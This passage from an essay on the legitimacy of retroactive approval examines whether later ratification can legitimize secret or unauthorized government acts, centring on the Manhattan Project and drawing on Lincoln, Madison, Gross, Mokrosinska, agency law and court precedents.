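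Jefferson did better in 1807, after a British frigate attacked the American ship Chesapeake while Congress was in recess. He bought munitions with money that Congress had not appropriated. He later told Congress what he had done, argued that waiting would have lost opportunities that might not return, and asked for its approval. Members of both parties broadly accepted the argument.

### Lincoln's two arguments

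Abraham Lincoln faced a larger emergency when the Civil War began in April 1861. Congress was not due to meet until December, and he ran the war without it for three months, according to the Library of Congress's note on *Lincoln's Message to Congress*. He called out the militia, blockaded Confederate ports and moved funds to defence. He also let his commanding general suspend habeas corpus, the right of a prisoner to have a court examine his detention. He called Congress into special session and explained his actions to it on 4 July.

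In a passage that Gross quotes, Lincoln said he had taken the early measures, "whether strictly legal or not", because the public seemed to demand them and necessity required them, and he had trusted Congress to ratify them. He added that he believed he had done nothing beyond Congress's constitutional power. This matters because Congress could hardly approve afterwards what it had no power to permit beforehand.

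Lincoln was more combative about habeas corpus, since Chief Justice Roger Taney had ruled in May that only Congress could suspend it. In his *Message to Congress in Special Session*, he asked whether "all the laws but one" should go unexecuted, and the government fall to pieces, to keep that one from being broken. He then denied that he had broken any law. The Constitution allowed suspension during a rebellion without specifying who could order it, and he thought its framers could not have meant for the danger to continue until Congress met. He left Congress to decide whether to legislate.

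On 6 August 1861 Congress ratified Lincoln's measures concerning the armed forces and militia, and in 1863 it passed a broader law protecting officials from liability. This sequence of action, report and vote is the best American precedent for ratification by Congress. However, as Gross notes, later presidents have mostly relied on the other argument, that the Constitution already gives them the emergency powers they need. Truman used this argument for the bomb project in October 1945, which left him nothing to ask Congress to ratify.

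### The Convention of 1787

The Constitution is a difficult case for the view that later approval can never repair a flawed decision. In February 1787 Congress recommended a convention of state delegates for the "sole and express purpose" of revising the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that then united the states. Any changes would need the consent of Congress and the states. The delegates met in secret in Philadelphia and instead proposed a new system of government.

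In *Federalist* no. 40, published in January 1788, James Madison answered the charge that he and the other delegates to the Constitutional Convention had exceeded their powers. He first noted that Congress had told them to revise the Articles of Confederation and to make the government adequate to the needs of the Union. If they could not do both, he argued, they should put an adequate government ahead of keeping the Articles.

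Madison admitted that the delegates had departed from their instructions in one respect. They were supposed to propose a plan for the legislatures of all thirteen states to confirm, but they had asked for the approval of the people instead, and the plan would take effect once nine states approved it. Madison thought it absurd that a majority in one state, amounting to a sixtieth of the country's people, could block the other twelve states. He dropped the objection because critics had hardly pressed it.

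His central argument was that the delegates had only given advice. Their plan was "of no more consequence than the paper on which it is written" until the people approved it. He argued that a whole people cannot act together without prompting, so someone has to begin with an unauthorized proposal. The people's disapproval would destroy the plan forever, and their approval would "blot out all antecedent errors and irregularities".

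The ratification of the Constitution is a strong defence of preparing something in secret. Voters in 1788 had not heard the Convention's debates, but they had the entire text and could reject it before it governed anyone. The case is weaker support for acting in secret, because a vote held before the Constitution took effect is closer to authorization than to later approval. The states only had to forgive the delegates afterwards for exceeding their instructions. Truman, by contrast, announced the atomic bomb sixteen hours after it destroyed Hiroshima. The Franck Report's proposal to demonstrate the weapon and seek approval before using it on Japan was closer to the method of 1787.

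Madison's treatment of the nine-state rule is the least convincing part of the essay. The delegates had changed the conditions for approving their own work, as if the treasurer had decided which owners could vote in September and how many votes she needed. Madison also argued, as a fallback, that people should accept good advice even from someone with no right to give it. That would hold however the people voted, so it concerns the merits of the plan. It is close to vindication, the judgement in hindsight that an unauthorized act need not be regretted, which does not make the act authorized.

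### Gross's model

Gross wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Americans were arguing over military tribunals and the detention of terrorism suspects. He criticized both of the usual approaches to emergencies. One holds the government to ordinary law whatever happens, and he thought it naive or hypocritical to expect a frightened government to comply. The other stretches the law to fit the emergency, through special statutes or generous interpretation by the courts, but the law tends to stay stretched after the danger has passed.

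Under his alternative, the Extra-Legal Measures model, the rule stays as it is, and officials may break it only for the public good and in the face of an extremely grave danger. They must then disclose what they did openly, candidly and fully. The public decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to approve. If it condemns the act, the official may have to resign, pay damages or stand trial.

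Under Gross's rule, an official remains exposed to the courts if the public decides "not to decide", whereas Locke would have treated the people's silence as consent. Approval has to be explicit and concern the particular act, so nobody can infer it from general satisfaction with the government or from relief that a war is over.

Gross bases the procedure on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's distinction between the "obvious question" of what to do and the "tragic question" of whether any available choice is free of serious moral wrong. In his main example, the police hold someone who has planted a bomb in a crowded shopping mall, and they are certain that only torture will reveal where it is. Gross would keep the ban on torture absolute, although he expects the investigators to break it. Afterwards, the public could agree that they had done the practical thing and still punish them because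 the ban matters more. The political philosopher Michael Walzer had described a politician who does what is necessary and admits that his hands are dirty, and Gross adds a public that decides what happens to him next.

Gross and Ní Aoláin (2006), in *Models of extra-legality*, distinguish the Extra-Legal Measures model from the realist position that law does not apply when a state's survival is in question. They quote Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, who said the 1962 naval quarantine of Cuba was "not a legal issue". On the realist position an official has nothing to confess, while under the Extra-Legal Measures model the law applies throughout and the official has to answer for breaking it.

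This is a better theory than Locke's or Jefferson's because it gives the public a real chance to say no, but it is looser about what counts as approval. Gross accepts either a law that shields officials from liability or the re-election of a leader who has been candid about what he did. He also lists ways to soften the outcome, such as a prosecutor declining to bring charges, a jury refusing to convict, or a pardon. But a prosecutor may drop a case because he expects to lose, and a president can pardon someone against the wishes of most of the country, so neither shows what the public thinks.

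### Captain Little's damages

*Little v. Barreme*, an 1804 Supreme Court case, shows that relief from liability can be very different from approval. During hostilities with France, Congress had banned commerce with French ports and authorized the President to order the seizure of ships sailing to them. But President John Adams ordered the navy to seize ships sailing either to or from French ports. Captain George Little's U.S.S. Boston and another American vessel captured the Flying Fish, a Danish-flagged ship coming from a French port.

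The Court upheld an award of damages against Little. Chief Justice John Marshall admitted that he had at first leaned towards excusing an officer who had followed orders, but concluded that the President's instructions could not "legalize an act which, without those instructions, would have been a plain trespass". In January 1807 Congress reimbursed Little for the damages, interest and charges.

Gross calls this a ratification, though he recognizes that Congress did not mean to make the seizure lawful. "Indemnity" is more exact, since Congress relieved an officer of the cost of his act without declaring the act right. The judgement against him and the limit Congress had put on the President both stood. A legislature can treat an official who acted in good faith fairly without deciding whether he should have acted.

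Officials also could not count on relief afterward. In 1815 General Andrew Jackson ignored a judge's writ of habeas corpus in New Orleans and imprisoned the judge, who later fined him $1,000 for contempt of court. Madison, by then president, refused to ratify Jackson's actions. Jackson paid the fine himself, and Congress took twenty-nine years to reimburse him.

### Two objections

Critics of the model fear that officials who are allowed to break the law in an emergency will come to break it at other times. Gross cites Justice Louis Brandeis, who warned in 1928 that a government "breeds contempt for law" when it becomes a lawbreaker. Officials who go unpunished once may claim that the emergency is still going on, and citizens may ask why they should respect rules that the government ignores. Some critics would therefore prefer to loosen the law temporarily, since Congress can repeal an emergency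 statute more easily than it can end a habit of lawbreaking among officials.

Gross replies that bending the law does more lasting damage. He draws on Justice Robert Jackson's dissent in *Korematsu* (1944), the case in which the Supreme Court upheld a military order excluding Japanese Americans from part of the West Coast. Jackson thought the order would lapse with the emergency, but that a judicial opinion approving it would remain available to any later official with a plausible claim of urgent need. An official who admits to breaking a rule at least acknowledges that the rule exists. He also has to give reasons and risk the public rejecting them, which should make him hesitate.

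The history of secret spending supports part of this. The War Department hid the bomb's cost under lawful headings, and secret spending continued after the war, first in the Atomic Energy Commission's accounts and later in the budgets of other programs.

The claim that officials will hesitate is less secure. Gross compares his model to the lawsuits that people have been able to bring against federal officers personally since 1971 for some violations of the Constitution. He concedes that the government now pays the officers' damages almost automatically. Whether the prospect of judgement restrains officials is an empirical question, but it cannot restrain them much if they know the verdict beforehand. Gross also admits that the model sets no limit on what a public may ratify. He answers with Judge Learned Hand's remark that no constitution or court can save liberty once it has died in people's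 hearts. The remark is true, but it does little to help a minority when the majority has approved its mistreatment.

The more serious objection for secret decisions is that an official who believes necessity lets him break the law may believe it also lets him ignore the duty to disclose what he did. Gross raises this objection himself in a footnote, citing the legal theorist Frederick Schauer. Nothing in the model prevents officials from concealing their actions this way, and those who most need to be judged have the strongest reason to do so.

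An official who hides an act gains no approval for it, because people cannot ratify what they do not know about. That alone does not bring the act into the open. Gross gives a more practical reason to expect disclosure. Officials fear lawsuits and prosecution, so when the crisis ends they will want an act of indemnity. To get one they must go to the legislature, which can then examine what they did.

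This worked in Little's case because the injured party knew which captain had taken the ship and could sue him. A secret program may injure nobody who can sue, or nobody who knows the program exists. If the officials also believe, as Truman did, that they acted within the law, they have no reason to seek an indemnity. Officials then face the least pressure to disclose the programs they have kept most secret.

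### Applying the model to the bomb

Jefferson, Lincoln and Little all acted openly, and the disputes over the purchase, the blockade and the captured ship were about whether they had the authority to act. Authority was less in doubt with the atomic bomb, because Congress had voted the money and the President was commander in chief in a declared war. Most members of Congress, however, did not know what the money was for. Some of the early spending may have been unlawful, but concealment was the greater fault, so a model built around confessing to illegality does not quite fit the case.

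Jefferson's purchase of munitions in 1807 makes the difference clearer. He spent money that Congress had not voted and then told Congress what he had bought, so it had a plain question to answer. The War Department got its money voted first and kept the purpose secret, so after the war Congress had no unlawful spending to approve. If the owners' association had kept a large fund for "improvements", the treasurer could have bought the land out of it and told the September meeting that there was nothing to vote on. She would have acted more lawfully, but the owners would have had less say.

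Gross's model can be adapted by replacing illegality with concealment. An official who keeps a major decision from the public would have to do it for the public good, reveal it fully once the reason for secrecy had passed, and ask for explicit approval of both the decision and the concealment. The bomb project meets the first requirement reasonably well, at least for the period when its leaders feared a German bomb.

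The record on disclosure is mixed. Truman's announcement was prompt, and the Smyth Report followed within a week. Smyth's admission that there had been no public debate comes closest to the candour that Gross requires. But Smyth was a physicist, and he made the admission in the last chapter of a technical history that opened with Groves's warning not to ask for more information. Truman's announcement did not mention that some of the project's own scientists had opposed a surprise attack.

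Nobody met the last requirement, because no president asked Congress for that approval. Under Gross's rule, the public has therefore decided not to decide, and the wartime decisions remain unratified. Elections did not ratify them either. Voters re-elected Roosevelt in November 1944 without knowing that the project existed. Truman won in 1948, when the project was public knowledge, but Gross counts an election only if the issue was a major part of the public agenda beforehand, and it would be hard to show that the result depended on Hiroshima.

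A supporter of ratification can accept all of this and say that the fault lay with Truman and Congress. The war was over by October 1945, and Truman could have sent Congress a resolution on the wartime project along with his request for a commission. Lincoln had reported on his own measures within three months of taking them. Some technical facts would have had to stay secret, but members did not need to know how to build a bomb to judge whether only seven of their colleagues should have been briefed.

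That reply is sound about the missing vote. It is less persuasive about disclosure, because concealment is harder to check than illegality. Anyone could compare Adams's order with the statute and see that the order went too far. When the fault is secrecy, the officials who kept the secret also decide how much of it to reveal, and the public has no independent way to tell whether their account is complete. The book-length official history released in August 1945 left out the agreement that Roosevelt and Churchill had signed at Quebec.

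## The view that legitimacy cannot be supplied afterwards

Some philosophers would say that by the autumn of 1945 it was too late for even a full account and an honest vote to make the wartime decisions legitimate. On this view, Congress could have thanked the officials, forgiven them or paid their legal costs, but it could not have retroactively given them the right to decide, which they had lacked in 1942.

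This view draws mostly on *Necessary but Illegitimate*, by the political philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska (2022). She argues that necessity cannot make secrecy legitimate in a democracy, but leaves open whether something else could. Her argument can be extended to ratification.

1. A government has authority to do something only if someone can give reasons for that authority before the act, and those reasons hold however the act turns out.
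2. The public cannot accept or reject reasons for an act it does not know about.
3. Officials who act in secret therefore act without the public's authority.
4. Later approval cannot change what the public was able to judge at the time. It can show only that people, looking back, do not regret the act.

If the treasurer of an owners' association buys land, her authority to buy it is the same whether the price later doubles or an old fuel tank turns up underneath. Had the New Mexico test failed in July 1945, Congress would probably have spent the autumn investigating two billion dollars of waste, as Byrnes had warned. But Roosevelt's right to approve the plants in December 1942 can hardly have depended on the result.

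A careful voter could try to set the results aside and judge Roosevelt on what he knew. He could have told the public in advance that he feared a German bomb, but he did not. So the argument cannot rest on the timing of reasons alone. Its defenders must also show that a good reason, kept private, does not give a leader the right to act.

### Good reasons and the right to decide

*Justification and Legitimacy* (Simmons 1999) distinguishes a state's justification from its legitimacy. Justifying the state means answering the anarchist, who thinks that no state could be both morally acceptable and worth having. This requires describing only one achievable kind of state that is morally permissible and better than having none. Legitimacy is a particular state's right to impose duties on particular people and enforce them. Simmons, following Locke, argues that this right comes from the actual history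 between the state and each person, above all from free and informed consent. On this view, if an invader forced an admirable constitution on a country, the new state would be of a justified kind but would have no right to rule.

Something similar seems true of single decisions. A historian might prove that building the bomb was the wisest course open to Roosevelt without proving that the choice was his to make. Simmons also rejects the idea, common among social scientists, that a government is legitimate if its people believe it is. By that standard, a state could make itself legitimate by indoctrination. The relief and pride that many Americans felt in August 1945 would therefore not be enough to make the decision legitimate, particularly since the government had written the announcement they were reacting to.

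Simmons's theory is hard for opponents of ratification to use, though. As he says himself, almost nobody chose the state they live in, so any consent they give comes after the state exists. His theory seems to let such consent make a state legitimate from then on, whatever its origins. His standard is also so high that hardly any government meets it. If authority requires each person's actual consent, even an open vote in 1942 would have had no authority over citizens who had never consented to the United States. An argument against secret decisions in particular needs a more modest premise, such as that citizens must at least be able to question what their government does.

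### Whether necessity can take the place of consent

Officials who keep secrets usually answer that they had no choice. Mokrosinska's example is the writer Gabriel Schoenfeld's defence of the Manhattan Project. Schoenfeld calls self-preservation "the most fundamental business of democratic governance" and thinks the project's contribution to it outweighed the loss of public accountability.

Mokrosinska objects that this treats violating citizens' right to hold officials to account as one more harm to weigh. Many philosophers hold that such rights bind until the harm from respecting them passes some threshold. She rejects this view, drawing on the legal philosophers Alon Harel and Assaf Sharon, partly because the government would set the threshold and could argue for lowering it whenever a new danger appeared. She cites the French government's use of emergency powers, two weeks after the 2015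 attack on the Bataclan theatre in Paris, to ban climate protests and put activists under house arrest. She also notes that when the British government vetoed the release of Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war, calling the case exceptional, the Information Commissioner pointed out that the most important minutes would always be exceptional.

Harel and Sharon write about torture. They accept that someone may have to break a fundamental rule to avert a catastrophe, but only as a single act that no rule permits. They argue that once a rule permits torture in emergencies, officials will treat it as an option in each new case, when most of the time they should not be considering it at all. Mokrosinska applies this argument to state power generally. She holds that authority works through principles, so necessity cannot give anyone authority, because it cannot be written into a principle. Like Harel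 and Sharon, she rejects the objection that officials need some rule for recognizing an emergency, because circumstances covered by a rule would no longer be exceptional, and officials would need a further rule to tell them when the first one applied.

The argument is more convincing about torture than about secrecy. Nobody thinks that considering a closed session corrupts a legislature, and legislatures regularly write rules about secrets, some of which hold. But the argument does weaken Schoenfeld's defence. If survival is enough to make a secret legitimate, and the people keeping the secret judge what survival requires, his defence sets no limit that anyone outside the government could enforce.

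### Deep and shallow secrets

Mokrosinska does think that some secrets are legitimate. In an earlier article, *Why states have no right to privacy* (2018), she argued that a democratic state's right to rule includes a right to secrecy. A valid law binds people because a body with the right to make laws made it, whether or not they like what it says. She reasons that if a decision's authority doesn't depend on its content, it doesn't depend on citizens knowing that content either. An elected president's secret order could therefore be as authoritative as a published one.

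That would make ratification unnecessary, since the public would already have given its authority at the election. But in her 2022 article she adds limits. A secret policy must respect the principles that political authority exists to serve, among them equality and self-government, and citizens must be able to oversee it, which requires them to know that there is a secret. She borrows a distinction from the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, who call a secret shallow if citizens know it exists without knowing its content, and deep if they do not know it exists. She classes the Manhattan Project as a deep secret and concludes that such secrets cannot have democratic authority.

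Whether the atomic bomb was a deep or a shallow secret depends on how one describes the project. Mokrosinska's example of a shallow secret is a military research programme whose content the public does not know. The bomb fits that description, since Americans in 1943 could hardly have doubted that the Army was working on secret weapons. It was a deep secret only if described more fully, as a single weapon able to destroy a city. Representative Engel knew that a huge project was consuming public money, which was more than his constituents knew but less than Rayburn did. It is probably better to ask whether people knew enough to raise the questions that mattered, and almost no one outside the project did.

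As a remedy, Gutmann and Thompson propose that officials admit they are keeping a secret and give their general reasons, so that citizens can debate whether secrecy is needed without learning what it covers. Roosevelt could have told Congress that he was spending a large sum on a weapon he could not describe. Thompson concedes that citizens who know so little may not be able to give valid authorization, and Mokrosinska adds that their debate still could not turn necessity into authority. Even so, Congress could have refused, an option it did not have with "Expediting Production".

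### What vindication is

On this view, later approval does something other than supply authority, which Mokrosinska calls vindication. She takes the term from the political philosopher David Owen's *Power, justification and vindication* (2020). Owen connects it with the familiar reaction to a politician with dirty hands, when people think he acted wrongly and are glad he did it. On Mokrosinska's account, a secret measure is vindicated if the political community, all things considered, would not regret it despite its moral costs.

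Owen's *On Vindication in Ethical Life* gives a fuller account, which deals with individual lives. To justify an act, a person must point to considerations that he could have applied when he chose. If they are good enough, nobody can uphold a complaint against him. To vindicate it, he looks at what the act brought about and asks whether he has reason to affirm it, or at least not to regret it. Owen's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined the painter Gauguin abandoning his family for Tahiti without knowing whether he could become a great artist, and then succeeding. Williams called this "retrospective justification", a phrase Owen thinks confuses the two kinds of assessment. Gauguin's success gives him, and people who love his paintings, reason not to regret his choice, but his family still has a complaint, and Owen thinks he may owe them recompense.

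An act can sometimes be vindicated even if it fails. Owen suggests that Claus von Stauffenberg, the German officer who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944, need not have regretted the attempt, because it showed the world that some Germans would risk their lives to resist. But other people must have reason to recognize the value of what the person achieved, so his own satisfaction is not enough.

Vindication is also provisional. Owen recalls the saying attributed to Solon that no one should call a man happy before he is dead, because later events can change what an earlier success meant. Vindication is therefore a poor match for a vote, which happens on a particular day. Congress could have resolved in October 1945 that it did not regret the bomb, but the first Soviet test was nearly four years away, and members who lived through the arms race might have wanted to vote again. If ratification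 is only a finding of no regret, it can never be final, whereas the point of asking the owners in September is to settle whose land it is.

The Gauguin case is hard to apply to a government. Gauguin looks back on a choice he made himself, but when a nation looks back, many of the people who decided are gone, some of those who suffered are dead, and most of those who express no regret sacrificed little for the result. On Owen's account, the injured still have a complaint, but Mokrosinska's test concerns the community as a whole, which may be quite content.

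### Consent to nuclear weapons

Mokrosinska's argument is about secrecy, and the bomb's existence stopped being a secret in August 1945. Two other American writers doubted that the public had recovered control even then. In 1953, seven years after the Atomic Energy Act, the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in an essay that the political processes of democracy "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016).

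Dahl later described the alternative to democracy as guardianship, rule by the few people who are qualified. In an essay drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl (1985) wrote that guardians would need the moral knowledge to recognize the public good, an understanding of the means to it, and virtue, meaning the ability and the will to pursue it. His objection, as summarized in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy*, is that leaving such decisions to a qualified few conflicts with political equality. Even the Interim Committee's scientific advisers had not claimed to be qualified in that sense. Dahl's objection still applies when the public is asked to ratify a decision only afterwards, because guardians have already made it.

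In her 2014 book *Thermonuclear Monarchy*, the literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues that the American Constitution cannot justify giving one person the power to launch nuclear weapons. *President Isn't Empowered to Use Nukes First*, a 1988 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, had similarly argued that if the speed and solitary action the weapons require do not fit the social contract, the country must give up either the weapons or the contract.

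In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, the political scientist Sterre van Buuren discusses Scarry's phrase and examines how much of this concentration of power is unavoidable. The usual defence, that a president may have only minutes to answer incoming missiles, does not apply to striking first. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide on nuclear use if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. Van Buuren also notes that lawmakers who approve an arsenal in the defence budget have not consented to any particular use of it. The Atomic Energy Act had not secured that consent either.

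Dahl and Scarry's complaint undermines the hope, which often accompanies ratification, that the public can regain control of a technology once it is no longer secret. It is not an objection to ratification itself, because it also applies to weapons that a legislature funds openly. After a large nuclear war, there might also be no public left to ask for approval.

### People harmed who cannot approve

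A separate argument holds that later approval comes from the wrong people. Truman acted in the name of Americans, but most of the people who died were Japanese. Estimates of the deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to 210,000. The dead included thousands of Koreans, many of them conscripted labourers, and about a dozen American prisoners of war.

Suppose the treasurer's builders had knocked down a neighbour's house while clearing the new land. A unanimous vote in September would settle matters between the treasurer and the owners, but the neighbour would still have no house and would not have been at the meeting. Van Buuren applies the same reasoning to nuclear weapons in general. Because their effects cross borders, a decision made within one country leaves out many of the people who should have a say in it.

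The people living near the Trinity test site in southern New Mexico are a different case, because they belonged to the public in whose name the government acted. The Army exploded the first atomic device there on 16 July 1945 without warning them and told newspapers that an ammunition magazine had blown up. Fallout landed on places where families grew their own food and drank rainwater. Some of the people nearby had no vote, because New Mexico barred Native Americans on reservations from voting until 1948. The others were a tiny part of the national electorate and knew nothing about the fallout.

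In 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which apologized to people who had lived downwind of the later tests in Nevada and offered them payments. It left out people downwind of Trinity, whom Congress included only in July 2025, in a large budget law. People who were in New Mexico for at least a year between September 1944 and November 1962, and who later developed one of the listed cancers, can claim $100,000, and survivors can claim for someone who has died. They must apply by the end of 2027.

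These payments fit Owen's account better than a theory of ratification. A government may owe compensation for an act without regretting it, and paying does not mean that the injured people agreed to the act. The eighty-year delay also shows how little a nation's general approval does for a small group within it. According to The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, secrecy also made it easier for France to poison thousands of civilians with radiation during its tests in Polynesia.

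### Adopted contracts and outvoted minorities

Defenders of ratification can point out that people often adopt bargains after the fact. If a man agrees to buy a boat in his sister's name without asking her, she can accept the deal, and she then owes the price as if she had sent him. She may accept even if she thinks the boat is a bad buy, perhaps to protect her brother from the seller. Her approval doesn't just show that she has no regrets, because it also creates a debt and a right to the boat. The fourth step of the argument is therefore false as a general claim.

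The example works because the sister commits only her own money. If a surgeon operates on a patient without asking her, although she was awake and could have answered, she may later thank him and drop any complaint, but he still operated without her consent. Approval afterwards can transfer debts and property, but it cannot supply permission to put someone's body at risk. Political decisions can commit money and also put people at risk. Americans could have accepted the cost of the plants and the promises to Britain as their own, though Congress in effect rejected the promises. But a vote in 1945 could not have given consent to the fallout on behalf of the people exposed to it.

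Ratifying a decision also means accepting its liabilities. A nation that accepted the bomb project as its own act would have accepted responsibility for the damage, so an honest vote of ratification in 1945 might have strengthened the New Mexicans' claim and brought them payment sooner.

One reply to the argument about the wrong approvers is that few public decisions have the approval of everyone they harm. People do not usually call a road illegitimate because the government built it through a farm over the farmer's objections. This reply has some force in the case of Hiroshima. An open vote of Congress in June 1945 would not have given the city's residents a voice, and Tokyo's residents had no vote on the firebombing that March, which the Army announced at the time. No country at war asks enemy civilians for their approval, so democratic approval, whether it comes before or after an attack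 on them, cannot settle whether the attack was right.

The reply is much weaker against the New Mexicans' case. The farmer can vote, speak at the hearing, go to court and move his animals before the bulldozers arrive, and these opportunities are much of the reason the majority may overrule him. The people around Trinity had none of them. The Army could not have held a public hearing without revealing the test, but it could have moved families out without telling them why. It had soldiers standing by to evacuate the nearby towns but never ordered them to do so.

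## The view that later approval counts only under conditions

The examples of the sister who accepts the boat and the patient who thanks her surgeon suggest that later approval sometimes has the same effect as permission, but not always. Lawyers have had to work out when it does, because people often do business through others who exceed their instructions. Their rules belong to the law of agency, which covers anyone (the agent) who acts for someone else (the principal).

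The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, wrote the standard American summary of agency law, the *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). Sections 4.01 to 4.07 deal with ratification. In *Ratification*, Deborah DeMott, the law professor who oversaw the drafting of the Restatement, explains the rules as a trade-off between consent and fairness. The principal's approval must express consent as real as the consent behind ordinary permission and must not be unfair to the third party, the outsider who dealt with the agent.

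### A house bought without permission

Suppose Ruth authorizes her agent, Daniel, to buy her a house for up to $350,000. On 1 March he signs a contract in her name to buy one for $400,000 and pays the seller a $20,000 deposit from her money. The seller has only Daniel's word that he may spend so much, so the contract does not bind Ruth. If she ratifies it, the law treats Daniel as having had her authority on 1 March.

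Ruth can ratify the purchase only if she knows what she is approving. On 1 April Daniel writes that the price is $400,000 and that similar houses sell for $410,000. Ruth thinks she is $10,000 ahead and agrees. But Daniel has left out a surveyor's warning that the foundations need $60,000 of work. She would be spending $460,000 on a house worth $410,000 in good repair, a loss of $50,000. The warning was a material fact, meaning one that would reasonably affect her judgement, and she did not know that she lacked it. Her approval therefore does not bind her, and she can still refuse the purchase once she learns of the warning.

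The Restatement has a similar disclosure rule for agents who want a principal to excuse disloyal conduct, but the agent need not disclose facts that the principal has said she does not wish to know. Legislators sometimes decline information in this way. Senator Truman came close to doing so in 1943, when he accepted Stimson's assurance about the plant near Pasco and stopped asking.

Ruth's timing matters too. Suppose the foundations are sound and she waits to see what happens to house prices. If the house is worth $450,000 by May, she can ratify and be $50,000 ahead. If it is worth $350,000, she can refuse, and the seller, who turned away another buyer at $395,000 in March, is $45,000 worse off. DeMott compares the right to ratify to an option that only the principal holds and that she can use after seeing how the market has moved.

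The Restatement reduces this advantage by requiring Ruth to ratify before circumstances change in a way that would make it unfair to hold the seller to the contract. If the seller discovers on 10 April that Daniel had no authority and withdraws, Ruth's approval on 12 April comes too late. Under English law, her approval would instead take effect from 1 March and override the withdrawal. German law lets the seller demand an answer and treats two weeks of silence from Ruth as a refusal. Legislatures use a similar default when they write laws that lapse unless renewed.

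Without such a rule, silence usually does not count as consent. Ruth does not consent by failing to answer Daniel's letter, even if she knows every material fact. A court may infer consent if she moves into the house, because she is then keeping what he obtained for her. But courts are cautious about this inference. DeMott describes a 2008 Colorado case in which a lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a state bar fund for such losses. The insurer argued that accepting this money ratified the settlement, but the court held that it did not clearly do so.

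Ruth must also accept the whole contract. If Daniel promised that the seller could stay in the garden cottage until December, she cannot take the house at $400,000 and strike out the promise. If he got the seller to sign by lying about Ruth's plans for the garden, she also accepts the legal consequences of the lie.

Finally, suppose the house is worth only $385,000 by May, and the seller has spent the deposit and cannot repay it. Ruth would lose $20,000 by refusing and $15,000 by going ahead, so she goes ahead. The seller can hold her to the contract, but under American law an approval given to avoid a loss does not release the agent, so she can still pursue Daniel for the $15,000. This rule is the most useful one for thinking about secret government decisions, because it shows that an approval can bind the approver to outsiders without releasing the person who left her with no good choice.

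### How courts treat approval by Congress

Courts have applied much of this to government. After American forces occupied the Philippines, the President ordered duties on goods entering the islands, including goods from the United States. He had no power to tax American goods this way after the peace treaty took effect in 1899, but officials kept collecting until Congress enacted its own tariff in 1902. Importers sued for refunds, and in 1906, while their suit was pending, Congress ratified the collection.

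The Supreme Court upheld the ratification in 1907, with two justices dissenting. Justice Edward White wrote in *United States v. Heinszen* that a principal can approve an unauthorized act if he could have permitted it in the first place and "when rights of third persons have not intervened". He thought it elementary that Congress could do the same. He held that the importers' claim to a refund had been subject to Congress's power to ratify from the moment they paid, so the condition about third parties gave them little protection.

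Congress was explicit in 1906, but it is harder to tell whether Congress approves a program by paying for it. In 1942 the Army removed Mitsuye Endo, an American citizen of Japanese ancestry, from Sacramento, and the government confined her in a camp. She petitioned for her release, and government lawyers eventually conceded that she was loyal. In *Ex parte Mitsuye Endo* (1944), Justice William Douglas held for the Court that the War Relocation Authority, the civilian agency that ran the camps, had no power to keep her there.

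A month after the President issued his order on military areas, Congress had openly ratified it by making it a crime to disobey the restrictions. But neither the order nor the statute mentioned detention, which officials added later, when inland states objected to letting the evacuees settle freely. The government also argued that Congress had approved detention by funding the Authority. The majority replied in a footnote that a lump sum for the whole program did not show that Congress had approved detention.

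Justice Owen Roberts agreed that Endo should go free but thought the majority was ignoring what Congress had done. Members had read the Authority's reports, heard testimony and had its published regulations before them when they voted the money. He thought this amounted to ratification, and that the Court should have gone on to hold the detention unconstitutional. Roberts had the better argument about what members knew, but the majority's rule is safer where someone's liberty is at stake because it requires legislators to say what they are approving. The vote for "Expediting Production" would fail both Roberts's test and the majority's.

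The Court was less demanding three years later in *Fleming v. Mohawk Wrecking & Lumber Co.*, where it treated appropriations as "confirmation and ratification" of the President's power to merge wartime agencies. The two decisions are compatible because funding an agency implies that Congress accepts its existence, but not everything it does.

Courts have been much less willing to ask what Congress knew. In private disputes, the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with complete knowledge of the relevant events. By contrast, in a case about the government's wartime control of wool, the federal court for the Southern District of Ohio (1922) said that courts always presume Congress acts with full knowledge and may not ask how it got that knowledge. A later case about telephone records shows that judges have not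 always kept to this presumption. Where they do, a vote has the same legal effect whether or not the members were well informed.

Courts enforce time limits on ratification. In January 1994, two days before the deadline, the Federal Election Commission asked the Supreme Court to hear a case against a political fund of the National Rifle Association. It filed without the required permission from the Solicitor General, the government's lawyer before the Court. He approved the filing in May, more than 120 days after the deadline. Chief Justice William Rehnquist's opinion in *Federal Election Commission v. NRA* (1994) applied agency law and dismissed the petition. Under that law, a person can ratify an act only if he could still do it himself, and by May the Solicitor General could no longer have filed. If his late approval had counted, he could have extended a statutory deadline whenever he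 liked.

Rehnquist's rule comes from a case about a filing deadline, and the Court did not consider acts that nobody can undo. It stretches the case too far to read the rule literally and bar any vote on Hiroshima because nobody in October 1945 could still decide whether to bomb it. But the reason for the rule applies more widely. Ratification is supposed to be a decision, and someone who can no longer choose either way is only giving an opinion.

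### Approving a kind of secret in advance

Agency law assumes that the person asked to ratify an act will eventually hear about it. But a government may have good reasons to tell its citizens nothing for years, and political theorists have asked what it owes them in the meantime. *Democratic Secrecy* (Thompson 1999) starts from the dilemma that citizens can't judge some policies because "the act of evaluating defeats the policy" (quoted in Chinen 2009, *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*). For example, police would lose surprise if they published the time of a raid.

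Gutmann and Thompson's remedy is for officials to admit that they are keeping a secret, which also limits what officials may hide. In their 1996 book *Democracy and Disagreement*, they allow officials to withhold the details of a policy but not the policy itself. Citizens decide in advance whether that kind of policy is justified, and review the details once officials have carried it out. Under this rule, a government that wanted secret prisons would need public approval to have them but would not have to say where they were.

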